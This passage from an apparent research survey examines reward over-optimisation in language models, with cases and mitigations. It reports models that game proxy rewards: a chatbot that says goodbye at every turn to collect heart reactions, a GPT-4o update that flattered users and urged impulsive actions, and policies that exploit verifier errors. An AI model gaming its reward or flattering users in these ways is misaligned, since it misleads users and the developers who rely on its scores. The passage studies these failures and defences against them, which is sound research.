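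Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples. The labels made this worse because crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful answers had chosen the more harmful of two responses at each step. The data therefore contained little about what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem.

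### Human ratings and live tests at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a chat model for characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which Meta developed from Llama 3.1 between January 2024 and April 2025. Before the public launch, both annotators and reward models compared new versions with their predecessors. Annotators chose the new version 50.2–52.5% of the time, while the reward models chose it 53.6–57.6% of the time. The smallest improvement the reward models predicted was larger than the largest one annotators reported.

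The annotators held live conversations, whereas the reward models scored responses to fixed prompts, so the two ranges aren't strictly comparable. Human comparisons with GPT-4o provide a check on both. The win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for version 3 to 46.2% for version 7. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means that each of the four new versions beat the one before it about 52.3% of the time on average, which is within the annotators' range and below the reward models'. If each had won 53.6% of the time, version 7 would have beaten GPT-4o in about 52% of comparisons.

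After the launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight more versions on randomly chosen users, typically for a week. It measured how regularly people used the characters (engagement breadth) and, among people who used them at all, how much they used them on average (engagement depth). Seven of the eight versions raised engagement. Version 11, for example, raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged (+0.05%) and lowered depth by 2.9%, although its reward-model win rate on prompts from users was 70.7%. Successful versions had usually scored between 50% and 65%. On prompts from internal testers, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They now treat a large difference between the win rates on the two sets of prompts as a warning, and aim for a win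 rate of about 60% and no higher than 65%.

The failure of version 12 is informative because the main training reward came from annotators' comparisons, while the live test measured what users did. But it is one failure, and Nie and colleagues don't report an experiment that separates over-optimisation from other changes in that version. The 65% limit also depends on the training method. Best-of-2 beats a single draw 67% of the time when scored by the reward model that chose the answer, even though it moves the policy by at most 0.19 nats. Meta set out to raise engagement, but engagement is weak evidence of whether the conversations were good for users.

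### User reactions as the reward

Other developers have trained directly on users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, fitted a reward model to heart reactions in the Meta AI chatbot, which users give to about 0.1% of messages. Across ten earlier chat models that had not trained on this reward, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of heart reactions in live tests. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the heart reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live test.

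| Weight on the heart reward | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The heart reward raised the number of hearts, so part of the proxy gain carried over to the signal that the reward model predicts. But hearts are an imperfect sign of a good answer, because users often leave one as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to receive one. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially when a user's message was unclear. Both models trained on the heart reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions. A live test that counted only hearts would have favoured the highest weight.

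Since the three versions differed only in this weight, the test shows that the weight caused the change in behaviour. The size of the smaller gain, 9.7%, is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval treats every prompt as independent, but Han and colleagues assigned users, not prompts, to the versions, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. The helpfulness score also came from a reward model, so people did not directly confirm the decline.

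*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training on a learned reward with training on users' actual behaviour in live tests of a video recommender. The learned reward raised watch time by 0.54% and video views by 0.51%, while training on actual behaviour raised them by 0.61% and 0.65%. The report warns that the learned reward can be exploited, but this may not explain the difference, because limited computing resources allowed the system to generate samples for the learned reward for only 1% of users.

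Developers can also tune models to win public votes. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it cited second place on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Lambert recounts that the score belonged to an experimental version that was tuned for Arena voters and gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The released model later ranked far lower. The experimental version's score was thus a poor guide to the model people could use, though this doesn't establish that the experimental version gave worse answers.

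### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of the training and the tests.

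The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing rewards. Its other changes included fresher data and a different use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably added to the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. It presents this as an early assessment. Lambert states more firmly that the rating signal overpowered the main rewards.

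The covariance formula for weak optimisation shows how changes that look harmless separately could have this effect together. Agreement with users becomes more common if it has a positive covariance with the total reward. As an invented example, suppose this covariance starts at −0.04 and three changes to the training each add 0.015. Any one or two of them leave the covariance negative, so agreement becomes rarer, but all three raise it to 0.005, so agreement becomes more common. Testing each change separately can therefore miss the problem.

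Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked fine, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches measured it. OpenAI released the update based on the user trial and later called this the wrong decision.

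The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because they shared a source of error. OpenAI's user trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, and patterns of use. If users reward agreement in the moment, a model trained on their ratings will also tend to do well in a trial that counts those ratings. The expert testers judged the model's behaviour by other standards, which may be why some of them noticed a problem.

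In this case, apparent gains in offline tests and user approval did not carry over to what OpenAI wanted from the model. There is no curve of golden reward against optimisation, so we can't tell whether a smaller weight on user ratings would have improved the model. The case also doesn't isolate the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no results for versions that left out one of them. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and would block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

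## Checkable answers, and which tests of a reward model predict the gain

Some tasks have a golden reward that is easy to compute and fairly reliable. A program can compare the final number in a maths solution with the known answer, or run code against a set of tests. The golden gain is then the rise in accuracy, which researchers can measure at every level of optimisation. They can also find out which tests of the reward model would have predicted that gain.

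### A learned verifier for school maths

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems. They trained GPT-3 models on 7,500 of the problems, had a model write 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. For each test problem, the verifier scored 100 new solutions and the system returned the highest-scoring one. This is best-of-100, with the predicted probability of correctness as the proxy reward. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that gave a single answer.

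Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem grew to 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier. Best-of-400 moves the policy by at most 5.0 nats.

By elimination, this decline comes from the verifier's own errors on solutions that are rare in ordinary samples. Human taste can't explain it, because the labels came from an answer key, and the researchers estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors. The labels accept a right answer reached by faulty reasoning, but so does the golden reward in this experiment. The verifier had also trained on solutions from the same model that wrote the test solutions. Pairing a large solution-writer with a small verifier worked better than pairing a small solution-writer with a large verifier, which led Cobbe and colleagues to suspect that verifiers often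 rely on fairly coarse cues.

### Newer reward models on maths and code

More recent reward models show little sign of this decline on maths, at least up to a few hundred draws. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, to generate 256 answers to each GSM8K test question and each of the 500 harder problems in MATH-500. They scored the answers with four public reward models. In the next table, pairwise accuracy is how often a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one.

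| Problems | Reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Best n | Fall in accuracy from best n to n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Skywork 1B | 74.6% | 24 | 0.5 points |
| MATH-500 | Skywork 3B | 77.2% | 160 | 0.1 points |
| MATH-500 | Skywork 4B | 81.2% | 256 | None |
| MATH-500 | Tulu 8B | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | Skywork 1B | 70.6% | 12 | 0.7 points |
| GSM8K | Skywork 3B | 73.1% | 12 | 0.5 points |
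| GSM8K | Skywork 4B | 80.3% | 24 | 0.3 points |
| GSM8K | Tulu 8B | 72.6% | 16 | 0.3 points |

All of these falls are within statistical error, so the results look more like levelling off than over-optimisation. But the runs end at n = 256, before the point where the 2021 verifier's accuracy began to fall. Huang and colleagues, who tested up to n = 8,192 on grade-school maths, found a loss with their weakest reward model.

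The choice of reward model can matter far more than the choice of n. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied best-of-64 to the same 500 problems with 14 reward models. With one 7-billion-parameter policy, accuracy ranged from 26.2% to 56.2% across the reward models. The two best were process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole.

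Results on code are worse. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes a published set of 32 responses per prompt from four language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on five checkable tasks. Gui and colleagues analysed 13 learned reward models on these responses. On MBPP+, a set of short Python exercises, six of the 13 had lower accuracy at n = 32 than at n = 1 or 2.

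| Reward model | Pairwise accuracy on MBPP+ | Best n | Fall in accuracy from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 points |

Choosing programs with four of these reward models gave worse results than taking the first program the language model wrote. One of the four, the Nemotron model, has 340 billion parameters, so large size did not prevent losses. The losses for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B are uncertain after accounting for the number of comparisons. All of these language models date from 2024, so the results may not carry over to much stronger ones.

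### Benchmark scores and the accuracy of the optimised policy

Developers usually test a reward model on a benchmark, a fixed set of response pairs in which one is known to be better. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) calls it an open question whether accuracy on such a set predicts how well the optimised policy will do. Kim and colleagues tested this on maths by scoring their 14 reward models with 16 benchmark designs and comparing the scores with results from best-of-n and PPO.

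They compare most designs by what they call the degree of overoptimization, γ. They fit Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve to gold results and to a reward model's results at up to 1,024 draws, then divide the area between the two curves by the area under the gold one. A perfect match gives a γ of 0. The gold results can come from a strong reward model or from checking whether answers are correct. Despite its name, γ can be large even when the gold curve never falls, because a gold curve that rises more slowly than the reward model's also leaves a large area between them.

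The next table gives r² for five of the designs, with correctness as the gold standard. An r² of 0 means a straight-line fit to the benchmark score explains none of the variation in the result, and 1 means it explains all of it. The last two columns are calculated from the scores Kim and colleagues publish for each reward model, and the PPO column covers only the ten reward models they used for PPO training.

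| Correct and incorrect solutions in the benchmark | r² with γ | r² with best-of-64 accuracy | r² with PPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench: one human solution, one from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| RM-Bench: three styles of a correct and of an incorrect GPT-4o solution | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| One GPT-4o solution, one incorrect solution from a random model | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
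| Three of each from various models, average over all pairs | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Three of each from various models, every correct one must outscore every incorrect one | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Scores on the maths pairs in RewardBench, the forerunner of RewardBench2, barely predicted the gain. One reason is that the correct solutions, written by humans, averaged 219 tokens, while the incorrect ones, written by GPT-4, were much longer. An OpenAssistant reward model scored 95.1% on these pairs but had the lowest best-of-64 accuracy of the 14 reward models. When GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions step by step, raising their average length to 407 tokens, the OpenAssistant model's score fell to 20.2%, apparently because it had been choosing the shorter solution.

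Tests also predicted the gain better when their incorrect solutions were more varied. When these all came from one language model, r² with γ was between 0.50 and 0.75, depending on the model. Drawing them from many models raised it to 0.82, and using nine per problem instead of one raised it to 0.94. Rewriting one solution in three styles, as RM-Bench does, added much less variety.

Some agreement between γ and best-of-64 is expected, because both come from best-of-n on the same problems. PPO is a more independent test, and γ still had an r² above 0.7 with PPO accuracy. But Kim and colleagues warn against treating γ as the final measure, and the last two rows of the table show why. These two designs use the same responses and differ only in the scoring rule. Scores under the stricter rule track γ and best-of-64 more closely but PPO less closely. Kim and colleagues argue that γ depends on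 the optimisation method, so a benchmark tuned to match it perfectly may suit only one method, which would be an instance of Goodhart's law. The evidence for this reversal is thin, since it rests on ten reward models whose PPO accuracies ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2%.

The paper's tests outside maths used nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. Its benchmark design tracked accuracy on code better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. On safety, RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the results. The r² for the paper's design wasn't significant either, although the rank correlation was above 0.6. A language model judged the safety results, which probably added noise.

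Frick and colleagues compared benchmark scores with the outcome of complete RLHF training. They trained versions of a language model with different reward models and measured the outcome by people's votes on Chatbot Arena. Among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse outcomes. Arena votes are an imperfect golden reward, as the Llama 4 episode showed, but they are closer to what a developer wants than accuracy on a fixed set of response pairs.

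### Scores that vary too little

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also uses their size. A reward model can therefore rank responses perfectly and still work poorly for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyses how long policy-gradient methods such as PPO take to raise the golden reward by a given amount. If the proxy reward has low variance over the initial policy's responses, the objective is nearly flat, and both the proxy and the golden reward rise slowly.

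The simplest form of policy gradient, with one adjustable number (a logit) per response and no KL penalty, shows how this works. If p(y) is the current probability of response y, the golden reward initially rises at a speed equal to

the sum, over responses y, of p(y)² · (r(y) − E_p[r]) · (r*(y) − E_p[r*]).

Suppose three responses are equally likely and have golden rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. A reward model that scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 ranks every pair correctly, and the speed is 0.0011. One that scores them 1, 0 and 0.1 ranks two of the three pairs correctly, but the speed is 0.05. At the same learning rate, the less accurate reward model raises the golden reward 45 times faster at first.

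In this example, the developer could fix the problem by multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50. A single multiplier isn't enough if the scores are well spread on some prompts and bunched together on others. The variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's responses clearly and give another's nearly equal scores. The best reward model for training can therefore differ between policies, and a benchmark that gives each reward model one score for all policies can't reflect this. However, the theorem is about speed, and large score differences that favour overrated responses would also speed up the harm.

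### Equal pairwise accuracy, different results

For best-of-n, where only the order matters, pairwise accuracy determines the golden gain exactly when n = 2. Suppose a fraction a of the responses to a prompt are correct, and a correct response outscores an incorrect one with probability w. Best-of-2 returns a correct response if both draws are correct, which has probability a², or if only one is correct and it scores higher, which has probability 2a(1 − a)·w. Subtracting the accuracy of a single draw, a, gives

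golden gain of best-of-2 = 2a(1 − a)·(w − 1/2).

So best-of-2 helps if w is above one half and hurts if it is below. The code results fit this. The two reward models with pairwise accuracy above 50% did best at n = 2, and the four below 50% did best at n = 1.

For larger n, two reward models with the same pairwise accuracy can give opposite results. Suppose half of all responses are correct. With a "steady" reward model, 30% of the responses in the lower half of its ranking are correct, and 70% of those in the upper half are. With a "top-flawed" reward model, 25% of the responses in the lower half are correct, 87.5% of those in the next 40% are, and only 25% of those in the top 10% are. Within each band, the order is unrelated to correctness. Both reward models have a pairwise accuracy of 70%.

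| n | Accuracy with the steady reward model | Accuracy with the top-flawed reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 62.1% |
| 8 | 69.8% | 51.7% |
| 16 | 70.0% | 36.6% |
| 32 | 70.0% | 27.1% |

From n = 9 onwards, selecting with the top-flawed reward model does worse than not selecting. Pairwise accuracy can't be used to detect this, because the highest-scoring 10% of responses are in relatively few of the pairs, while best-of-16 picks one of them more than 80% of the time.

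### Tail excess

Gui and colleagues propose measuring the top of the ranking directly. Their statistic, tail excess, is the average golden reward of the highest-scoring responses minus the average golden reward of all responses. For the top eighth of responses, it is +20 points with the steady reward model and −12.5 points with the top-flawed one. Tail excess depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or shifting them doesn't change it. Computing it requires golden rewards for a sample of responses.

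Write Q(u) for the average golden reward of responses at rank u, with ranks from 0 to 1 as in the KL formula for best-of-n. Raising n by one changes the result only if the new draw outscores the best of the previous n. For any rank u, the previous best lies below u and the new draw above it with probability uⁿ·(1 − u). The value of one more draw is therefore

the sum of uⁿ·(1 − u) × (the change in Q at u),

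over every rank where Q changes, or an integral if it changes smoothly. With the top-flawed reward model, Q rises by 0.625 at u = 0.5 and falls by 0.625 at u = 0.9. Going from two draws to three is worth 0.625 × (0.125 − 0.081), or +2.75 points. Going from three to four is worth 0.625 × (0.0625 − 0.0729), or −0.65 points, so accuracy peaks at n = 3.

Gui and colleagues use this formula to prove that, as n grows, the golden reward changes direction at most as many times as Q does. If Q rises and then falls, the golden reward either has a single peak or falls from the start, so a developer can stop at the first extra draw that doesn't raise it.

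A flaw's position in the ranking determines how large n must be before the flaw matters. For a golden reward between 0 and 1, a flaw confined to the top share δ of the ranking can change the result by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ, the chance that at least one of n draws falls in that share. For a flaw in the top 10%, this limit is 19 points at n = 2 and 81 points at n = 16. For a flaw in the top 0.1%, it is only 3 points at n = 32, so a test with 32 responses per prompt can't show that best-of-1,000 is safe. The share used to measure tail excess also has to suit n. Measured over the top quarter, tail excess would be +12.5 points for the top-flawed reward model, which gives no warning of the flaw.

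Whether the golden reward ever declines depends on the kind of error. When the noise is independent of a bounded golden reward, best-of-n follows the same pattern that Kwa and colleagues found for score thresholds. Normal noise never causes a decline, while heavy-tailed noise eventually brings the golden reward back to that of a single draw. With Laplace noise, whose exponential tails fall between these two cases, the golden reward levels off. If half of all responses are correct and the Laplace noise has a scale of 1, the highest-scoring responses are correct 73% of the time, however large n is.

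Normally distributed noise is harmful if it is larger on bad responses. Suppose half of all responses are correct. Scores have mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct responses, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for incorrect ones. A correct response then outscores an incorrect one 67% of the time, but only 14% of the responses that score 4 are correct, because the incorrect responses have the wider spread. As n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n falls towards zero.

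### Simulations and benchmark results

Gui and colleagues first checked these predictions by simulation, with up to 512 draws and a golden reward that had a standard deviation of 1. Normal noise never led to a decline, but noise with the four heaviest tails they tried always did. With the heaviest tail, using a better reward model, whose correlation with the golden reward was 0.95 instead of 0.5, moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the later fall from 0.50 to 0.30, but didn't prevent it. Noise with only slightly heavy tails led to no decline by n = 512, although in theory one must come eventually.

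When the simulated noise was normal but largest on the worst responses, the golden reward declined in four of six cases. In the worst case, it peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 1.94 standard deviations, ending below the level of a single draw. One of the failing reward models had a pairwise accuracy of 83%.

A controlled test on MATH-500 kept the 256 answers per problem fixed and changed only the reward models' input. With the usual input, the top 1% of answers by Tulu's score were correct 5.4 points more often than average. When the researchers removed the question and presented the answer as if a user had written it, the top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average. Accuracy then peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, and fell by 6.0 points by n = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). Replacing the question with a placeholder in the normal chat format caused no clear decline, so the unfamiliar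 format seems to matter more than the missing question. With Skywork 4B, accuracy kept rising up to n = 256 under both changes.

Gui and colleagues used Frick and colleagues' data to compute tail excess from the four highest-scoring of the 32 responses to each prompt. It was negative in six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, which are the six code results in the earlier table. To see whether tail excess could guide a decision, they chose a limit on n using half of the prompts and measured its effect on the other half. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests in total. The limit reliably helped in only nine.

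Tail excess was good at identifying the nine cases where the limit helped. Given one of these and one of the other 121, both picked at random, it indicated more risk for the first 98% of the time. Pairwise accuracy did so 97% of the time, a difference within statistical error. The spread of the highest scores, which a developer can compute without knowing any correct answers, did so only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The top-flawed pattern, in which pairwise accuracy is good but the top scores are unreliable, is possible in theory and occurs in simulations. It does not explain the failures in these data, because the reward models that failed on code were also close to guessing, or worse, on ordinary pairs.

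Pairwise accuracy probably predicted so much more here than in Kim and colleagues' test of RewardBench because Gui and colleagues computed it on the same task, and on responses from the same language models, as they used for best-of-n. A reward model's tail excess can change sign when the language model changes. On code, the tail excess of Eurus-7B was +13.0 points for programs by Llama-3-8B and −12.7 points for programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five failing reward models also had positive tail excess for some language models and negative for others.

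The incorrect programs that these reward models scored highest were not obviously broken. Compared with other incorrect programs, they were about 13% longer and somewhat more likely to parse without errors, define the requested function and include documentation. They more often came with an explanation outside the code, but less often included examples or tests.

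## Trials of methods that try to keep more of the gain

A method can keep more of the gain by raising the peak, which is the highest average golden reward at any level of optimisation, or only by delaying or softening the fall after it. Suppose best-of-n with an ordinary reward model peaks at 60% accuracy and falls to 45% by n = 1,000, while a new method reaches 60% and stays there. The new method looks 15 points better at n = 1,000, but stopping the ordinary method at its peak would have worked equally well. Many trials report results at only one high level of optimisation, so their results don't show whether a method raised the peak or only delayed or softened the fall.

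### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same response. If they disagree, at least some of them must be wrong, so disagreement can warn of an error without any golden rewards. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores r₁, …, r_k of k reward models:

mean: the average of the scores

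worst case: the lowest of the scores

uncertainty-weighted: the average of the scores − c × the variance of the scores

The number c sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement. In the crashing-program example, five reward models might score the correct fix and the long wrong fix as follows.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
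| Correct fix | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Long wrong fix, overrated by one model | 3.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| Long wrong fix, overrated by all five | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

If only one of the five models makes the mistake, the mean still ranks the wrong fix first, but the other two rules don't. If all five make it, none of the rules helps. The worst-case rule also needs the models' scores to be on a common level, which comparisons alone don't provide. If one model's scores were all 3 points lower than the others', it would always give the lowest score, and the other four would have no influence.

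Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' experimental design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data, which differed only in the order of that data and the random starting values of their final layer. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

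The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. The gold score never fell with the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rule, but it fell with the mean when the labels were noisy. At the largest n, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies scored up to about 30% higher than single proxies with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. These percentages combine any rise in the peak with the fall that the ensemble avoided. They also depend on where the gold score's zero is set, so the shape of the curves is better evidence than the percentages.

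The PPO results are more informative about the peak. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the final gold score, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered its score considerably. With noisy labels, the two rules matched or beat the average single model at every penalty strength tested. Those strengths included the ones that suited single models best, so the ensembles probably did more than delay the fall in gold score.

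Under noisy labels, the variance between the five proxies grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when PPO optimised their mean score, but grew by only about 20% when it optimised the uncertainty-weighted score. This is what one would expect if PPO exploits individual models' mistakes. Ensembles of four and five proxies performed about equally well, and both usually did better than ensembles of three. The benefit remained when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy.

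### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members make. In the Gaussian example, where the golden reward and the noise each have variance 1, suppose half of the noise variance comes from an error common to all reward models. Averaging k models leaves a noise variance of 0.5 + 0.5/k. The golden gain of best-of-16 is then 1.25 for one model, 1.40 for five, and 1.44 for infinitely many. If the five models' errors were fully independent, the gain would be 1.61. Averaging therefore raises the golden gain, but the shared error soon limits the improvement.

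Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether ensembles of reward models work better when their members are more varied. They compared ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning, as in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and the separately pretrained ensembles did best. But the optimised policies still showed several kinds of reward hacking that every member of the ensemble rewarded.

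They also found that optimising one reward model didn't necessarily raise the score from another trained on the same data. The comparisons in the data leave many scores undetermined, so these scores vary between training runs. An ensemble can average out this part of the error. But if annotators chose confident answers over correct ones, every model in the ensemble learns that preference, however it was pretrained, and averaging doesn't remove it.

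Pretraining each member of an ensemble separately takes a lot of compute, so developers have looked for ensembles that need less, though their members tend to have more in common. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several. One design puts multiple output layers on a single shared model. Another gives each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a shared model. In a comparison of the two, the adapters worked better against reward hacking. A third design averages the parameters of several trained reward models into one, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. However, the averaged model provides no disagreement to measure, so this design can't be combined with an uncertainty penalty.

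### Penalising unfamiliar responses

A reward model can also be unreliable on a response because it was trained on few similar ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) estimates how unfamiliar a response is and subtracts a penalty from its score. This penalty changes each response's score separately, whereas the chi-squared penalty discussed earlier limits how far the whole policy moves.

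The method has three steps.

1. Take a hidden layer of the reward model, which turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and leave it fixed.
2. Train a small second network to predict those numbers, using ordinary responses from the policy.
3. Choose among n new responses by r − c·(squared prediction error).

The second network predicts well on responses like those it trained on and badly on unusual ones, so its error measures how unfamiliar a response is. Training it requires prompts but no labels. The method reverses a reinforcement learning technique that gives an agent a bonus for prediction error so that it explores new situations.

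Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and scored them with an OpenAssistant reward model. They trained the second network only on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, then tested it on other GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks mostly outside maths. The golden reward was whether the final answer was correct. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

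| Score used to choose the answer | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points and reduced the later fall from about 8 points to 1.5. The paper reports a 15.5% improvement, but this compares peak accuracy with the penalty to accuracy at n = 512 without it. When both are measured at n = 512, the improvement is 9.6 points, or 13%.

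On the other two tasks, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. Even on GSM8K, the best results in a test of different weights came when familiarity counted four times as much as the reward model. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from picking typical answers. Part of it may come from formatting, since the researchers note that the penalty favours answers in the required format, and their example of a highly rated wrong answer ignores that format. The main results don't include a natural comparison, returning the language model's most frequent final answer, which needs no reward model.

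Two further tests show that the measure of unfamiliarity matters. When the second network predicted the output of a random network instead of the reward model's hidden layer, the penalty reduced the fall but didn't raise the peak. At the same weight of 0.8, accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2% to 74.9%, while the peak dropped from 78.9% to 78.1%. Larger second networks predicted the hidden layer more accurately but led to worse choices of answer, apparently because they also predicted well on unusual responses, where the penalty depends on them predicting poorly.

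Because the penalty is based on unfamiliarity rather than error, it also lowers the scores of unusual answers that are better than anything the policy normally produces. It also does nothing about mistakes in the scoring of ordinary answers. If the policy often produces confident wrong answers, the penalty treats them as familiar, and the reward model can keep scoring them too high.

### Choosing how far to optimise

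Stopping at the right point requires some golden rewards, but not a separate set for every n. Suppose a developer has N responses to a prompt, with golden rewards for all of them, and sorts them from the lowest proxy score to the highest. If best-of-n draws n of these N at random, it returns response number i when it draws that response and takes the other n − 1 from the i − 1 below it. The probability of this is

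C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 4 and n = 2, the probabilities are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Averaging the golden rewards with these weights gives an unbiased estimate for every n up to N, and Coste and colleagues used this formula for their curves.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduced HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses proxy and golden rewards for a sample of responses to find the setting with the highest average golden reward. It can tune n in best-of-n or the softness λ in soft best-of-n. It also works for best-of-Poisson, a new method in which the number of draws is 1 plus a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ.

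Best-of-Poisson replaces the whole number n with a continuous setting μ. As before, let u be a response's rank under the reference policy. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of that response by n·uⁿ⁻¹, so averaging over the Poisson distribution gives a multiplier of

(μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)).

This is close to an exponential function of u, which is the form the ideal KL-penalised policy takes when the proxy scores are the ranks themselves. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, at equal proxy reward, the KL divergences of the two policies differ by at most 0.007 nats. A developer can therefore approximate different KL penalty strengths by changing μ, without training a model for each.

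Tuning n or μ finds the peak golden reward but can't raise it, because the reward model and the policy determine the golden reward at every n. In the crashing-program example, lowering n from 16 to 4 raises the chance of a correct fix from 19% to 53%, but no n does better than 53%. With a perfect reward model, four draws would give the correct fix 76% of the time.

Changing the selection method can move the peak, because different methods give different weights to the same responses. In the same example, the ideal KL-penalised policy gives the correct fix at most 38% of the time at any λ. The exponential multiplier gives the long wrong reply so much weight that it starts to dominate while vague replies are still common.

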